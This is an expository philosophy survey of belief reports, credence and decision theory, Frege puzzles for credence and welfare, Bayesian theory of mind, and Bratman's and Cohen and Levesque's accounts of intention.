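By the ordinary rule for identity, if Hesperus is Phosphorus and Asher believes that Hesperus is bright, then Asher believes that Phosphorus is bright. It is therefore inconsistent to accept both premises and deny that he believes Phosphorus is bright. In classical logic, the inference follows from the principle that identical things share all their properties and the rule that what holds of everything holds of each thing we can name. *To Teach Modal Logic* (2015) explains in its discussion of Quine that anyone who lets substitution fail must therefore give up one or the other.

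Bacon and Russell restrict the rule about names. Their models have an *inner domain*, which "everything" and "something" range over, and a larger *outer domain*, which names can also refer to. Suppose the inner domain contains only *v*, the outer domain contains *v* and *v′*, and "*v* = *v′*" counts as true. Let "Hesperus" refer to *v* and "Phosphorus" to *v′*, and let only *v* be believed to be bright. Then everything in the inner domain is believed to be bright, but Phosphorus is not. Bacon and Russell use these models only to prove that their logic is consistent, and do not think that Venus is really two objects.

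They also have to restrict the rule for properties. Their logic implies that Phosphorus has every property that Hesperus has, so the contradiction would return if "believed by Asher to be bright" counted as one of these properties. They therefore deny that the two differ in any property, even though Asher believes something about Hesperus and not about Phosphorus.

This approach preserves Quine's distinction between having a suspect and merely believing there is a culprit. An inspector may believe that Jack the Ripper committed the Whitechapel murders even though there is nobody he believes committed them. In Bacon and Russell's logic, this is consistent even if Jack the Ripper exists.

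They also argue that distinguishing between propositions more finely is not enough to preserve the ordinary rule for identity. Suppose "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" express different propositions. Since Hesperus is Phosphorus, the rule implies that the proposition that Hesperus is bright is the proposition that Phosphorus is bright. So the rule has already failed, unless the names refer to something else after "the proposition that", as Frege thought they did in belief reports.

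Caie, Goodman and Lederman (2019), in *Classical Opacity*, make the opposite choice. They keep the classical rules for "everything" and "something", and explore the view that identical things can differ in their properties. The ancients knew that Hesperus was visible at night, so there is a planet they knew to be visible at night. Hesperus has this property, but Phosphorus, the same planet, does not. Their logic must block this argument for substitution:

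1. Hesperus is Phosphorus.
2. So for a property to belong to Hesperus just is for it to belong to Phosphorus.
3. So for *being known to be visible at night* to belong to Hesperus just is for it to belong to Phosphorus.
4. So the ancients knew that Hesperus was visible at night if and only if they knew that Phosphorus was.

The logic has two versions, Applicativism and Purity. Step 2 does not follow from step 1 in Applicativism, and step 3 does not follow from step 2 in Purity. Applicativism seems the better choice because it preserves the principle that identical properties belong to the same things.

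Caie and colleagues also suggest treating failures of omniscience as cases of opacity. Perhaps "Athens is a city" expresses the same proposition as "Athens is a city, and either Athens is a city or there are neutrinos". The Greeks knew the first and not the second, just as the ancients knew something about Hesperus and not about Phosphorus. In discussing degrees of belief, List (2024), *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*, similarly groups unproved theorems with pairs of names. This unifies the two problems attractively, but it does not combine well with Purity. If sentences that are equivalent in elementary logic express the same proposition, Purity implies that the ancients knew that Phosphorus was visible if Hesperus was, simply because they knew that Hesperus was visible if Hesperus was.

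It is hard to accept that one thing can differ from itself, an idea Bacon and Russell call "barely intelligible". Diehl and Mount (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Opacity*, object that it conflicts with how we count, since we ordinarily infer from a difference in properties that there are two things. They argue that both logics conflict with the ordinary view that the world consists of individual objects, and that people who want substitution to fail should instead think of the world as endlessly divisible stuff. That is a lot to accept for the sake of a theory of belief reports. Caie, Goodman and Lederman describe their own study as exploratory, and Goodman and Lederman have elsewhere defended the view that the context shifts between the two reports, so that substitution never really fails.

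Keeping the classical rules also makes action harder to explain. If the inspector believes that Jack the Ripper is the murderer, Caie and colleagues' logic implies that there is someone he believes to be the murderer. It therefore loses the distinction between having a name for the murderer and having a suspect, which matters for predicting whether he will arrest anyone. Bacon and Russell's logic does better here, but it does not settle when having a name for someone amounts to having a suspect.

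Some recent logicians have gone back to adding new kinds of object or new operators. *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (2025) gives a complete set of rules for two kinds of knowledge: knowing that some agent exists, and knowing of a particular agent that it exists. This distinction is close to the one between Quine's two readings. *Guises and Perspectives* (2026) proposes a "Guise Logic" in which variables can stand for guises as well as for properties, propositions and worlds. If "Superman" and "Clark Kent" stand for two guises, the rule for identity does not allow us to swap them, just as it did not allow McCarthy to swap his concepts of Mike's and Mary's numbers. But the basic formula of Guise Logic relates a proposition to a guise, whereas McCarthy's related it to Pat. To predict what Lois will do, we would also need a rule connecting the attitudes of guises to the actions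 of the person who has those guises.

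## Beliefs and desires as probabilities and utilities

Suppose that Jay, who wants to avoid Sally, isn't sure whether she will be at the party, and that a band he likes is playing there. Whether he goes depends on how likely he thinks she is to come and how much he would mind meeting her. Hintikka's logic cannot predict what he will do, because in it Jay either believes that she is coming or does not. Decision theorists replace belief with *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and desire with *utility*, a number for how strongly someone favours an outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the person's credence in the state of the world that would produce it:

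- EU(*A*) = *p*(*s*₁) × *u*(*A* in *s*₁) + *p*(*s*₂) × *u*(*A* in *s*₂) + ...

The theory predicts that people will choose the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose that going to the party has a utility of −10 for Jay if Sally is there and 20 if she is not, and that staying at home has a utility of 0. If his credence that she will come is 0.7:

- EU(go) = 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 20 = −1
- EU(stay) = 0

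So Jay stays at home. If a friend's remark lowers his credence to 0.6, going has an expected utility of 2, so he goes, even though he likes the band and dislikes Sally as much as before.

The zero point and the unit of utility are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. Doubling all of Jay's utilities and adding 5 would not change any of his choices. The numbers 0.7 and 0.3 look less arbitrary, but it is not obvious what makes them right.

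### Ramsey's way of measuring belief

In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to work out someone's credences and utilities from their preferences among bets. Applied to Jay, who would rather have a holiday than a book, the method goes roughly as follows:

1. Find something Jay doesn't care about in itself, such as how a coin lands. If he is indifferent between "the holiday if heads, the book if tails" and "the book if heads, the holiday if tails", his credence in heads is 0.5.
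2. Give the holiday a utility of 1 and the book a utility of 0. If he is indifferent between a bicycle and "the holiday if heads, the book if tails", the bicycle has a utility of 0.5. Further bets of this kind fill in the scale.
3. Offer him "the holiday if Sally comes to the party, the book if she doesn't". If he is indifferent between this bet and a prize with a utility of 0.7, his credence that she will come is 0.7.

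Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's representation theorem*, considers the theorem a solution to the problem of measuring partial belief that in many ways nobody has surpassed. L. J. Savage and Richard Jeffrey later proved similar results from different assumptions. Savage distinguished acts, states of the world and outcomes, whereas Jeffrey assigned a credence and a degree of desirability to propositions, including those about the agent's own actions.

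Results of this kind are called *representation theorems*. A typical one starts from axioms for preferences, such as *transitivity*, which requires that someone who prefers *X* to *Y* and *Y* to *Z* also prefers *X* to *Z*. It then shows that if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, there are a probability function *p* and a utility function *u* such that the person prefers one act to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Savage's theorem gives a single *p*, but Jeffrey's sometimes allows several.

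Real preferences often violate the axioms. In a problem of a kind devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between 2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most take the certain 2,400. They then choose between a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, and most take the second. If nothing has a utility of 0, these two choices imply:

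- *u*(2,400) > 0.33 *u*(2,500) + 0.66 *u*(2,400), and so 0.34 *u*(2,400) > 0.33 *u*(2,500)
- 0.33 *u*(2,500) > 0.34 *u*(2,400)

No utilities satisfy both. Meacham and Weisberg also point out, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, that many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. One could adjust the utilities to fit this behaviour by supposing that these shoppers enjoy a bargain more when it is a larger fraction of the price. But if every impulse and habit counts towards utility, the claim that people maximise it tells us very little.

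### Different minds with the same preferences

Even if Jay's preferences satisfied every axiom, he might not have the credences the theorem assigns to him. Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that the same preferences also fit numbers that are not probabilities. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a short proof, which replaces each credence *p* with *c* = 9*p* + 1, and expected utility with the sum of *c* × *u* − *u* over the possible states. Each term is (9*p* + 1)*u* − *u* = 9*pu*, so every act's value is nine times its expected utility and the acts keep their order. Jay's credences of 0.7 and 0.3 become 7.3 and 3.7, and going to the party is worth −9 instead of −1, but he still stays at home.

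This example need not worry someone who thinks credences are real states of mind, since *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* suggests that *p* and *c* may describe the same state on different scales. But the paper also describes an alternative that is harder to dismiss. Suppose Jay thinks Sally is only as likely as not to come, but everything matters more to him if she does. Good and bad outcomes count 1.4 times as much when she is there and 0.6 times as much when she isn't. Going is then worth 0.5 × (−14) + 0.5 × 12, which is again −1. The same adjustment accounts for all his other choices, including those in Ramsey's test, which assumes that Jay values the holiday equally whether or not Sally comes.

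Suppose Jay thinks either that Sally will probably come or that the chances are even. These are different states of mind, and he would answer differently if asked, but his preferences alone do not tell us which he is in. Meacham and Weisberg make the general point with a cash machine, which we can represent as a tireless human bank teller even though it isn't one. They also imagine Sherlock Holmes acquiring the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty while keeping his own preferences. The representation theorem would still assign Holmes his old credences, because his preferences haven't changed.

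Meacham and Weisberg object to defining "credence" and "utility" as whatever numbers the representation theorem gives. They argue that most people would then have neither, since their preferences violate the theorem's axioms. The definition would also make it pointless to advise anyone to maximise expected utility, because everyone who had credences and utilities would already be doing so.

Their criticism is convincing against anyone who thinks belief and desire are nothing more than preferences among bets. It is less damaging to interpretationists such as Lewis, who also consider a person's evidence. If three mutual friends have told Jay that Sally is coming, it is more charitable to attribute to him a credence of 0.7 than 0.5.

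### Whether a desire could be a degree of belief

Decision theory represents credences and utilities with separate functions, which fits Smith's Humean view that beliefs and desires are distinct states. An opponent might hold that wanting something is no more than believing it to be good. Lewis tested this idea in "Desire as Belief" (1988) and in a sequel of 1996. For each proposition *A*, let *A*° be the proposition that *A* is good. If we measure desires on a scale from 0 to 1, the *desire-as-belief thesis* is that a rational person always desires *A* exactly as strongly as they believe *A*°:

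- *V*(*A*) = *P*(*A*°)

Lewis argued that this leads to a contradiction. He assumed *invariance*, the principle that learning *A* does not change how desirable *A* is. Suppose that Ruth is unsure whether the council will build a bypass (*A*) and whether building it would be good (*A*°):

1. By the thesis, her desire for the bypass is *P*(*A*°) now, and would be *P*(*A*°|*A*), her credence in *A*° given *A*, if she learned that the council was going to build it.
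2. By invariance, these are equal, so *P*(*A*°|*A*) = *P*(*A*°). That is, *A* and *A*° are independent. Call this number *g*.
3. The thesis is meant to hold whatever she learns, so *A* and *A*° must remain independent after every update. Suppose she learns *E*, the proposition that *A* or *A*° is true. She might learn this from someone who tells her that the council only ever turns down good schemes.
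4. Let *e* be her earlier credence in *E*. Since *A*° entails *E*, her new credence in *A*° is *g*/*e*. If *e* is less than 1 and *g* is more than 0, this is higher than *g*.
5. Since *A* also entails *E*, learning *E* makes no difference once we suppose *A*. Her new credence in *A*° given *A* is therefore still *g*.
6. So *A* and *A*° are no longer independent, which contradicts step 3.

If Ruth starts with a credence of ½ in each, *e* is ¾. After the update, her credence that the bypass would be good is ⅔, but her credence that it would be good given that the council builds it is still ½. The proof fails only in trivial cases, where she is already certain whether the council will build the bypass or whether building it would be good.

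Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, replied that the desire for *A* should match the credence that *A* is good *given that A is true*. Learning *A* leaves this credence, *P*(*A*°|*A*), unchanged, so the proof fails at its first step. Price's revision is sensible, because someone deciding whether to want the bypass should think about what would be true if it were built. But it also slightly weakens the thesis, because Lewis had already shown that a conditional credence is not in general the credence in any single proposition. On Price's version, there may therefore be no proposition that Ruth believes exactly as strongly as she wants the bypass.

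Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argued that a rational person desires things in proportion to their *expected* goodness. This is consistent with decision theory, and Broome thought that both Humeans and their opponents should accept it. *Desire Beyond Belief* explores another way to answer Lewis, which is to treat "good" as an indexical like "I" or "now". If Ruth's "The bypass is good" expresses a different proposition once her state of mind has changed, her credences before and after the update are about different things, so Lewis cannot equate them.

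Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, found a class of cases in which the original equation and invariance are both true. They divide each possible world into a non-evaluative part, such as what gets built, and an evaluative part, such as what is good. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its two parts. Learning a purely non-evaluative fact then cannot change a purely evaluative credence, so *A* and *A*° remain independent. The remark that the council only turns down good schemes is partly evaluative, because it links what the council does to what is good. Bradley and List think that someone who learns of such a link should expect some of their evaluations to change, so there is no longer any reason to accept invariance. They conclude that Lewis's argument is valid only when one of its premises is implausible.

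This is a good reply, but it works for fewer desires than it seems to. Whether the bypass would be good depends partly on how much traffic it would carry, so for most ordinary desires *A*° is not purely evaluative. Bradley and List think the most defensible version of the thesis covers only complete descriptions of the non-evaluative facts. For a desire like Ruth's, their reply depends on giving up invariance.

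There is independent reason to give up invariance. *Desire, expectation, and invariance* shows that it conflicts with the standard formulation of Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis was using. Jeffrey's numbers measure how welcome a piece of news would be, and something one already knows is no longer news. But the same paper refutes, without using invariance, every version of desire-as-belief that allows only two levels of goodness. Lewis therefore seems to have been right to reject the simple equation, though not for the reason he gave. It doesn't follow that no belief can motivate by itself. The woman's conviction that adultery is wrong can keep her faithful even if no equation relates her credences to the strengths of her desires.

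### A bet on George Orwell

George Orwell was the pen name of Eric Blair. Tom has read Orwell's novels and knows Eric Blair as a customer at the local café, but does not realise that they are the same man. Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, uses a case like this to argue that reports of credence are opaque, just as many philosophers think reports of belief are. Tom can have a high credence that Orwell is a writer and a low credence that Blair is.

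Let these credences be 0.9 and 0.2. A ticket costs 4 and pays 10 if the man named on it is a writer, and Tom values money in proportion to its amount. The ticket's expected value to him depends on the name:

- "Orwell": 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5
- "Blair": 0.2 × 10 − 4 = −2

Tom will buy the first ticket and refuse the second, although both pay out in the same circumstances. If *p* assigns a single number to the proposition that this man is a writer, the expected utility formula must mispredict his choice about one of the tickets.

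Followers of Salmon could say that Tom has both credences in the same proposition, each under a different guise. But to predict what Tom will buy, the formula would have to include the guise. Mahtani considers several ways of adapting Salmon's view to credence and argues that each either makes credence opaque after all or runs into serious problems.

David Chalmers had already argued that the trouble extends to learning from evidence. The main example in his *Probability and Propositions* is Utterson, the lawyer in Robert Louis Stevenson's story, who doesn't know that Dr Jekyll is Mr Hyde. Utterson has a credence of 0.1 that Jekyll has schizophrenia, but it would be 0.9 if he learned that Jekyll had a certain trait. He then sees that Hyde has the trait. If "Jekyll has the trait" and "Hyde has the trait" express the same proposition, Utterson has now learned it, and the usual rule for updating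 credences requires him to raise his credence about Jekyll to 0.9. But he has no reason to do so, since nothing he has seen suggests that Hyde is Jekyll.

Chalmers's other example is a real piece of detective work. In the 1980s, someone calling herself Wanda Tinasky wrote witty letters to newspapers in northern California. Many readers suspected the novelist Thomas Pynchon, but in 1998 the English professor Don Foster compared the texts and concluded that the author was a little-known poet, Tom Hawkins. Suppose that Foster began with a credence of 0.5 in each man, and that the similarities he found had a probability of 0.99 if Tinasky was Hawkins and 0.01 if not. By Bayes's theorem, his new credence that Tinasky was Hawkins should be:

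- (0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99

This looks like ordinary good reasoning. But if the proposition that Tinasky is Hawkins contains only the man himself, it is the proposition that Hawkins is Hawkins. Foster was certain of that from the start, so he had nothing to find out.

One response is that probability theory is an idealisation. It already requires people to be certain of every logical truth, the counterpart of logical omniscience, and perhaps of true identities too. Williamson, in *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles*, notes that models of this kind tend to ignore such differences in how people think of things, to gain simplicity and mathematical power. This is a fair defence of the models for many purposes, but it does not help anyone predict which ticket Tom will buy or explain what Foster discovered.

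### What credences could be in

Chalmers's *Frege's Puzzle and the Objects of Credence* assigns credences to sets of *epistemically possible scenarios*, ways the world might be for all someone can tell without investigating it. In some scenarios Tinasky is Hawkins and in others she is Pynchon, and Foster's evidence made the second group very unlikely.

Christian List's model keeps the rules of probability while letting Tom's two credences differ. It starts with a list of sentences and specifies which combinations of them are *tenable* for a given person, for example because the person cannot tell that they conflict. A "world" in this model is a tenable combination that includes either each sentence or its negation. With only the sentences "Orwell is a writer" and "Blair is a writer", Tom has four worlds, and one possible set of probabilities is:

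| | Blair is a writer | Blair is not a writer |
|---|---|---|
| Orwell is a writer | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Orwell is not a writer | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The rows and columns add up to a credence of 0.9 that Orwell is a writer and 0.2 that Blair is, and the four numbers add up to 1, so Tom's credences are coherent. Suppose he learns that Orwell is Blair, and this only rules out the two worlds in which just one of them is a writer. The remaining probabilities are 0.15 that both are writers and 0.05 that neither is. Rescaled to add up to 1, they give him a credence of 0.75 under both names.

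In *Replies to commentators* (2024), Mahtani welcomes List's model as the sort of framework she had been aiming for, but raises some doubts about it. A student may be unable to see that the axioms of arithmetic conflict with the denial of some difficult theorem, so the axioms and the denial should be tenable together. List requires that any tenable combination can be extended to a complete world. But a complete world would also settle every step of the theorem's proof, and the student might well notice a mistake in one of those steps. Mahtani also asks what rationality would still require if a person's whims could decide which combinations are tenable. List's model shows that Tom's credences can obey the laws of probability, but it doesn't specify which failures to notice a connection are reasonable.

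### One patient under two names

Mahtani thinks that much of decision theory needs changing if credences are opaque. According to some principles, people should adopt an expert's credences, but Tom might defer to Orwell and not to Blair. She also argues that the acts, states and outcomes in a decision table are all in opaque contexts, and applies this to the *two-envelope paradox*. Someone holds one of two sealed envelopes and knows that one contains twice as much as the other. If the envelope in hand contains *x*, the other contains either 2*x* or *x*/2. If these are equally likely, switching is worth 1.25*x* on average, so it seems best to switch. But the same reasoning would favour switching back. If we instead call the smaller sum *s*, keeping and switching are both worth 1.5*s* on average. Mahtani argues for a general restriction on which decision tables are acceptable. Some such restriction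 is clearly necessary, because "the sum in this envelope" stands for *s* in one state and 2*s* in the other, while the first calculation treats it as one fixed amount.

Her most surprising conclusion concerns welfare economics. According to the *ex ante Pareto principle*, one should not choose a policy if another offers everyone at least as good prospects and offers someone better ones. A person's prospects are their expected welfare, calculated with the decision-maker's credences. In Mahtani's *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* (2020), a doctor called Penelope has one dose of a medicine and is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda. Reception tells her that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones will be late. Penelope doesn't know which of them is Alice, and thinks the two possibilities equally likely. She can give the whole dose to whoever arrived first, which is worth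 10 to that patient and leaves the other with 0, or split it, which is worth 4 to each:

| Policy | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Penelope can think of the same two patients as Alice and Belinda or as Ms Smith and Ms Jones. If she uses their first names, "first come, first served" gives both of them better prospects than splitting the dose, so the principle forbids splitting it. If she uses their surnames, "first come, first served" gives one of them worse prospects, so the principle forbids neither policy.

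Mahtani argues that excluding descriptions such as "the first to arrive" and keeping only proper names would not solve the problem, because it is easy to make up a name for whoever fits a description. She also shows that the problem arises almost whenever a decision affects several people and the decision-maker is unsure of anything. For example, when a coin has rolled out of sight under the sofa, we can use "Frank" for Chris if it landed heads and for Dom if it landed tails, and "Fred" for the other one. Frank is a real person, and his prospects may differ from those of both Chris and Dom.

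Mahtani considers two ways to repair the principle. The first counts a policy as better if it comes out better under *some* suitable set of names. But we can nearly always invent names that spread the total welfare evenly, so the policy with the higher expected total would nearly always count as better, and the principle would amount to utilitarianism. She prefers the second, which requires that a policy come out better under *every* suitable set of names and so allows Penelope to split the dose.

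Luc Bovens objects in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (2024) that the repaired principle no longer applies in some cases where it should. Mahtani accepts this in her reply, but argues that the old principle is incoherent and so isn't an alternative. The loss is serious, because the principle appealed partly because it seemed to settle many cases. Still, her example shows that "everyone's prospects" is not well defined until someone has said how to pick people out.

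### Working backwards from movements

Expected utility theory predicts what someone will do from their credences and utilities. Some psychologists think that people run roughly the same calculation in reverse when they work out what others believe and want. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, based their model on a *principle of rationality*, the expectation that agents will act efficiently to achieve their goals. An observer considers various combinations of beliefs and desires, asks how likely each would have made the observed movements, and applies Bayes's theorem:

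- *P*(beliefs, desires | movements) ∝ *P*(movements | beliefs, desires) × *P*(beliefs, desires)

This is close to Dennett's procedure for predicting a rational agent, with probabilities added.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, tested the idea with short animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck visit the campus, but it has only two parking spaces, and a building hides one of them from the student's starting point. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, goes far enough round the building to see the Lebanese truck in the other space, then turns back and eats at the Korean one. Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food, although no Mexican truck appears.

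The model reaches the same conclusion. Suppose that the three possible favourites are equally likely at first. A student who liked Korean food best would be very unlikely to walk past the Korean truck, and one who liked Lebanese food best would be very unlikely to turn back, so suppose this route has a probability of 0.05 in each case. Suppose the probability is 0.6 if the student likes Mexican food best and thinks the Mexican truck may be round the corner. The probability that Mexican food is the favourite is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05 + 0.05), or about 0.86. The model has to infer the belief along with the desire, because a student who was sure that the Mexican truck was elsewhere would have had no reason to look round the corner.

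People who watched the animations rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had expected to find round the corner. The model's inferences matched the desire ratings closely and the belief ratings somewhat less closely. A simpler model, in which the student always knew where the trucks were, matched the ratings less well. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach so that the model also infers what the agent has seen.

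These models avoid some of the difficulty that Zynda raised about preferences. The same walk could come from a mild liking for Mexican food and a strong expectation of finding it, or from a craving and a weak expectation. Observers can often choose between these explanations because they know what the student could see and have some idea of what students usually like. The models' fit with people's ratings is evidence about how people *attribute* beliefs and desires. It doesn't show that the student's mind contains credences and utilities, since observers might share a useful but false theory.

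Later work applies the method to sentences about belief. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) infer an agent's goals, beliefs and plans together, then check statements about the agent's beliefs against the result. This matched people's judgements much better than a version that ignored the agent's plans. Their *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) reports a further experiment, in which people watched an agent search a maze for keys, hidden in boxes, that it needed to reach its goal. They rated sentences about what the agent believed. A language model translated each sentence into a logical formula, and a program calculated how plausible the formula was, given the agent's movements. The program's ratings correlated highly with people's, including for sentences about what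 the agent knew, what it thought more likely and what it believed falsely. When the language models GPT-4o and Gemini Pro rated the sentences directly, their ratings matched people's much less closely.

Tom would be harder to model than the agent in the maze. An observer who described the world only by which people are writers would have to treat his buying one ticket and refusing the other as a mistake. To infer his beliefs from his purchases, the observer must also allow that Tom may not know Orwell and Blair are the same man.

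## Whether intention is a state of its own

Expected utility theory has no separate place for intentions. If Jay's credences and utilities favour staying home from a party tonight, the theory predicts that he will stay home, whether he decided this morning or only when the party began. Yet people often decide well before they act. Someone can intend to write a book review without having opened the book. Philosophers disagree about whether an intention like this is a combination of beliefs and desires or a third kind of state.

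Davidson at first thought he did not need a third state besides belief and desire. In 1963 he held that if a man flips a switch with the intention of turning on the light, "with the intention" does not refer to anything in his mind besides his primary reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he came to see that this account could not cover cases like the unwritten review, where there is no act yet for a reason to explain. In 1978 he identified an intention with an unconditional judgement that the act is desirable.

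Other philosophers looked for a better combination. Robert Audi proposed in 1973 that people intend to do something if they believe they will do it and have a suitable desire to. Wayne Davis objected that the belief and the desire might be unrelated. For example, a man may want to leave a bar and believe he will, but only because he expects the landlord to throw him out. Davis therefore required the belief to rest on the desire, but then the belief merely reflects what the desire is already doing. Sinhababu and Michael Ridge have since defended reductions of intention to desires and beliefs about means.

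Michael Thompson rejects the idea that an intention is a state of mind. He thinks that to intend to do something is already to be on the way to doing it, even if one has hardly begun. English usage gives this view some support, since we can say "She is visiting the zoo next Thursday" before she has taken any steps. But someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route may have taken a wrong turn. She is then not on the way to walking home by the shortest route, and it is hard to explain what she is doing without mentioning her intention.

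### Settling a question in advance

The best-known case for a third state comes from the American philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that people are planners and that their intentions are typically parts of larger plans. These plans coordinate what a person does at different times and with other people. Without plans, a person would have to work out what to do afresh at every moment, and people don't have enough time to do that.

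*BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig 2015) illustrates the theory with someone who would like to go to Paris next spring. While she only desires to go, whether she will go is an open question. Once she intends to go, she has settled that question and has to decide which weekend to go and whether to take the train or a plane. She does not reconsider every morning whether to go. Her intentions also rule out some later options, so once she has decided on the train, she has no reason to compare flights.

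Desires do not rule out options in this way. Bratman observed that he could rationally want to play basketball and to finish his paper today, knowing that he could not do both, but that it would be irrational to intend both. He held that a person's intentions must be consistent with each other and with the person's beliefs, so that the person could carry out the whole plan if those beliefs were true.

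An intention can also settle a question that beliefs and desires leave open, as when someone picks one of two equally good routes. Bratman used such cases against Davidson's later view. If an intention were the judgement that one act is better than every alternative, this person could not intend to take either route. If it were only the judgement that an act is no worse than the alternatives, the person would intend to take both.

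A reductionist can reply that choosing a route makes someone believe they will take it, and that this belief is enough to keep them from making plans that depend on taking the other. But people can intend things they do not expect to do. Bratman might intend to stop at a bookshop on his way home while knowing that he tends to go into "automatic pilot" on his bicycle and may well forget. He then plans to stop without believing that he will. Some philosophers answer that he intends only to *try* to stop. This doesn't help much, because if he forgets, he will not try either.

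The requirement of consistency raises the problem of opacity again. Oedipus intends to marry Jocasta and also intends never to marry his mother. He cannot carry out both intentions, but he is not irrational, since he doesn't know that they conflict. Bratman admitted in a footnote that his explanation of consistency faces deep problems of this sort, and compared them with those raised by beliefs about Cicero, who was also called Tully. His theory needs some account of how a person thinks of the people and things in their plans.

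It is also hard to say why people should stick to their intentions. Bratman's original answer was that the habit benefits people in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with defending promise-keeping by its general usefulness. If reconsidering would clearly be better on a particular occasion, the usefulness of the habit does not seem to be a reason against reconsidering. This is a difficulty for Bratman's view of what is rational, but the argument for a third state relies mostly on his description of how intentions normally work, which the difficulty does not affect.

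### Two targets and one reward

Bratman also asked how intending to do something relates to doing it intentionally. On what he called the *Simple View*, anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it. To test this, he imagined a video game in which a player guides a missile towards a target. The game is difficult and the player doubts that he will succeed. But he is skilled and hits the target in just the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally.

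Now suppose that the player is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once. There is a reward for hitting either target, but the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both. If he is about to do so, they shut down. He knows this, and decides that trying for both still gives him the best chance of a reward. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. Bratman's argument then runs as follows:

1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
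2. If the Simple View is true, he intends to hit target 1.
3. He is trying for target 2 in exactly the same way, so he intends to hit target 2 as well.
4. He knows that he cannot hit both, and it is irrational to intend two things that one knows to be incompatible.
5. But he is not irrational, because trying for both is a sensible strategy.
6. So the Simple View is false.

On Bratman's account, the player intends something else, such as to try to hit each target. A person who acts intentionally must intend *something*, but it need not be what they do intentionally.

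In Bratman's game, the player follows each target separately and adjusts each missile to its own target, so it is hard to deny that he hits target 1 intentionally. One could object to this first step by saying that he intentionally hits only *one of the two targets*, which he can consistently intend. The objection would be right if he instead had a single gun and aimed it at the pair.

The fourth step is more doubtful. Hugh McCann thinks that the demand for consistency can give way when there is enough to gain, so the player may reasonably intend to hit each target. He objects that if the player does not intend this, Bratman needs several other states that closely resemble intention, since the player surely moves his hand with the intention of hitting target 1. Richard Holton suggests that the player has two *partial* intentions, much as someone can have some credence in each of two incompatible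 propositions.

Even if the argument succeeds, it gives little support to the idea of a third state. A philosopher who explains actions by desires and beliefs does not need the Simple View, and can say that the player hits target 1 intentionally because he wants to hit it and believes that steering the missile may do it. Bratman described his case against the desire-belief model in this paper as indirect. The game shows, at most, that one cannot identify intentions simply by asking what people do intentionally, and the evidence for a third state has to come from planning.

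### Goals that an agent will not drop

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, two researchers in artificial intelligence, turned Bratman's ideas into a logic. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), defined intention by more basic notions, including belief and choice. An agent *chooses* that *p* if *p* is true in all the worlds it has selected from those compatible with its beliefs. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out the definitions, which go roughly as follows:

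- *A* has *p* as an *achievement goal* if *A* believes that *p* is false now and chooses that *p* be true later.
- *A* has *p* as a *persistent goal* if *p* is an achievement goal that *A* will not drop before believing either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.
- *A* *intends* to do an act if *A* has the persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that it was about to happen.

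The last clause excludes accidents. Someone who intends to ring a bell and then falls against it has not carried out the intention.

The original definition also let an agent drop a goal if the reason for it no longer held. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, a student comes home late without a key and plans to climb over the wall. Another student then opens the door. The first student has not climbed the wall and could still do so, but sensibly gives up the plan.

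Meyer and colleagues find it surprising that Cohen and Levesque defined intention at all, because Bratman had argued that it could not be reduced to other attitudes. But the conflict is smaller than it looks, since their definition includes the stability that Bratman thought ordinary desires lacked. They define intention as a kind of persistent goal, and whether a goal is persistent depends on what the agent would have to learn before giving it up, not only on what it currently believes and wants. Reductionists can therefore accept much of what Bratman said about planning if they add this stability to their account of desire.

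Munindar Singh pointed out in 1992 that, on this definition, an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. An agent that has just rung a bell intentionally believes that it has done so, and it cannot have as an achievement goal something it believes is already true. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend acts for their outcomes. A lumberjack wants a deeper cut from each stroke, so no two strokes have quite the same aim. This explains the lumberjack's strokes, but a man may tap a table twice for no particular reason, and both taps seem intentional.

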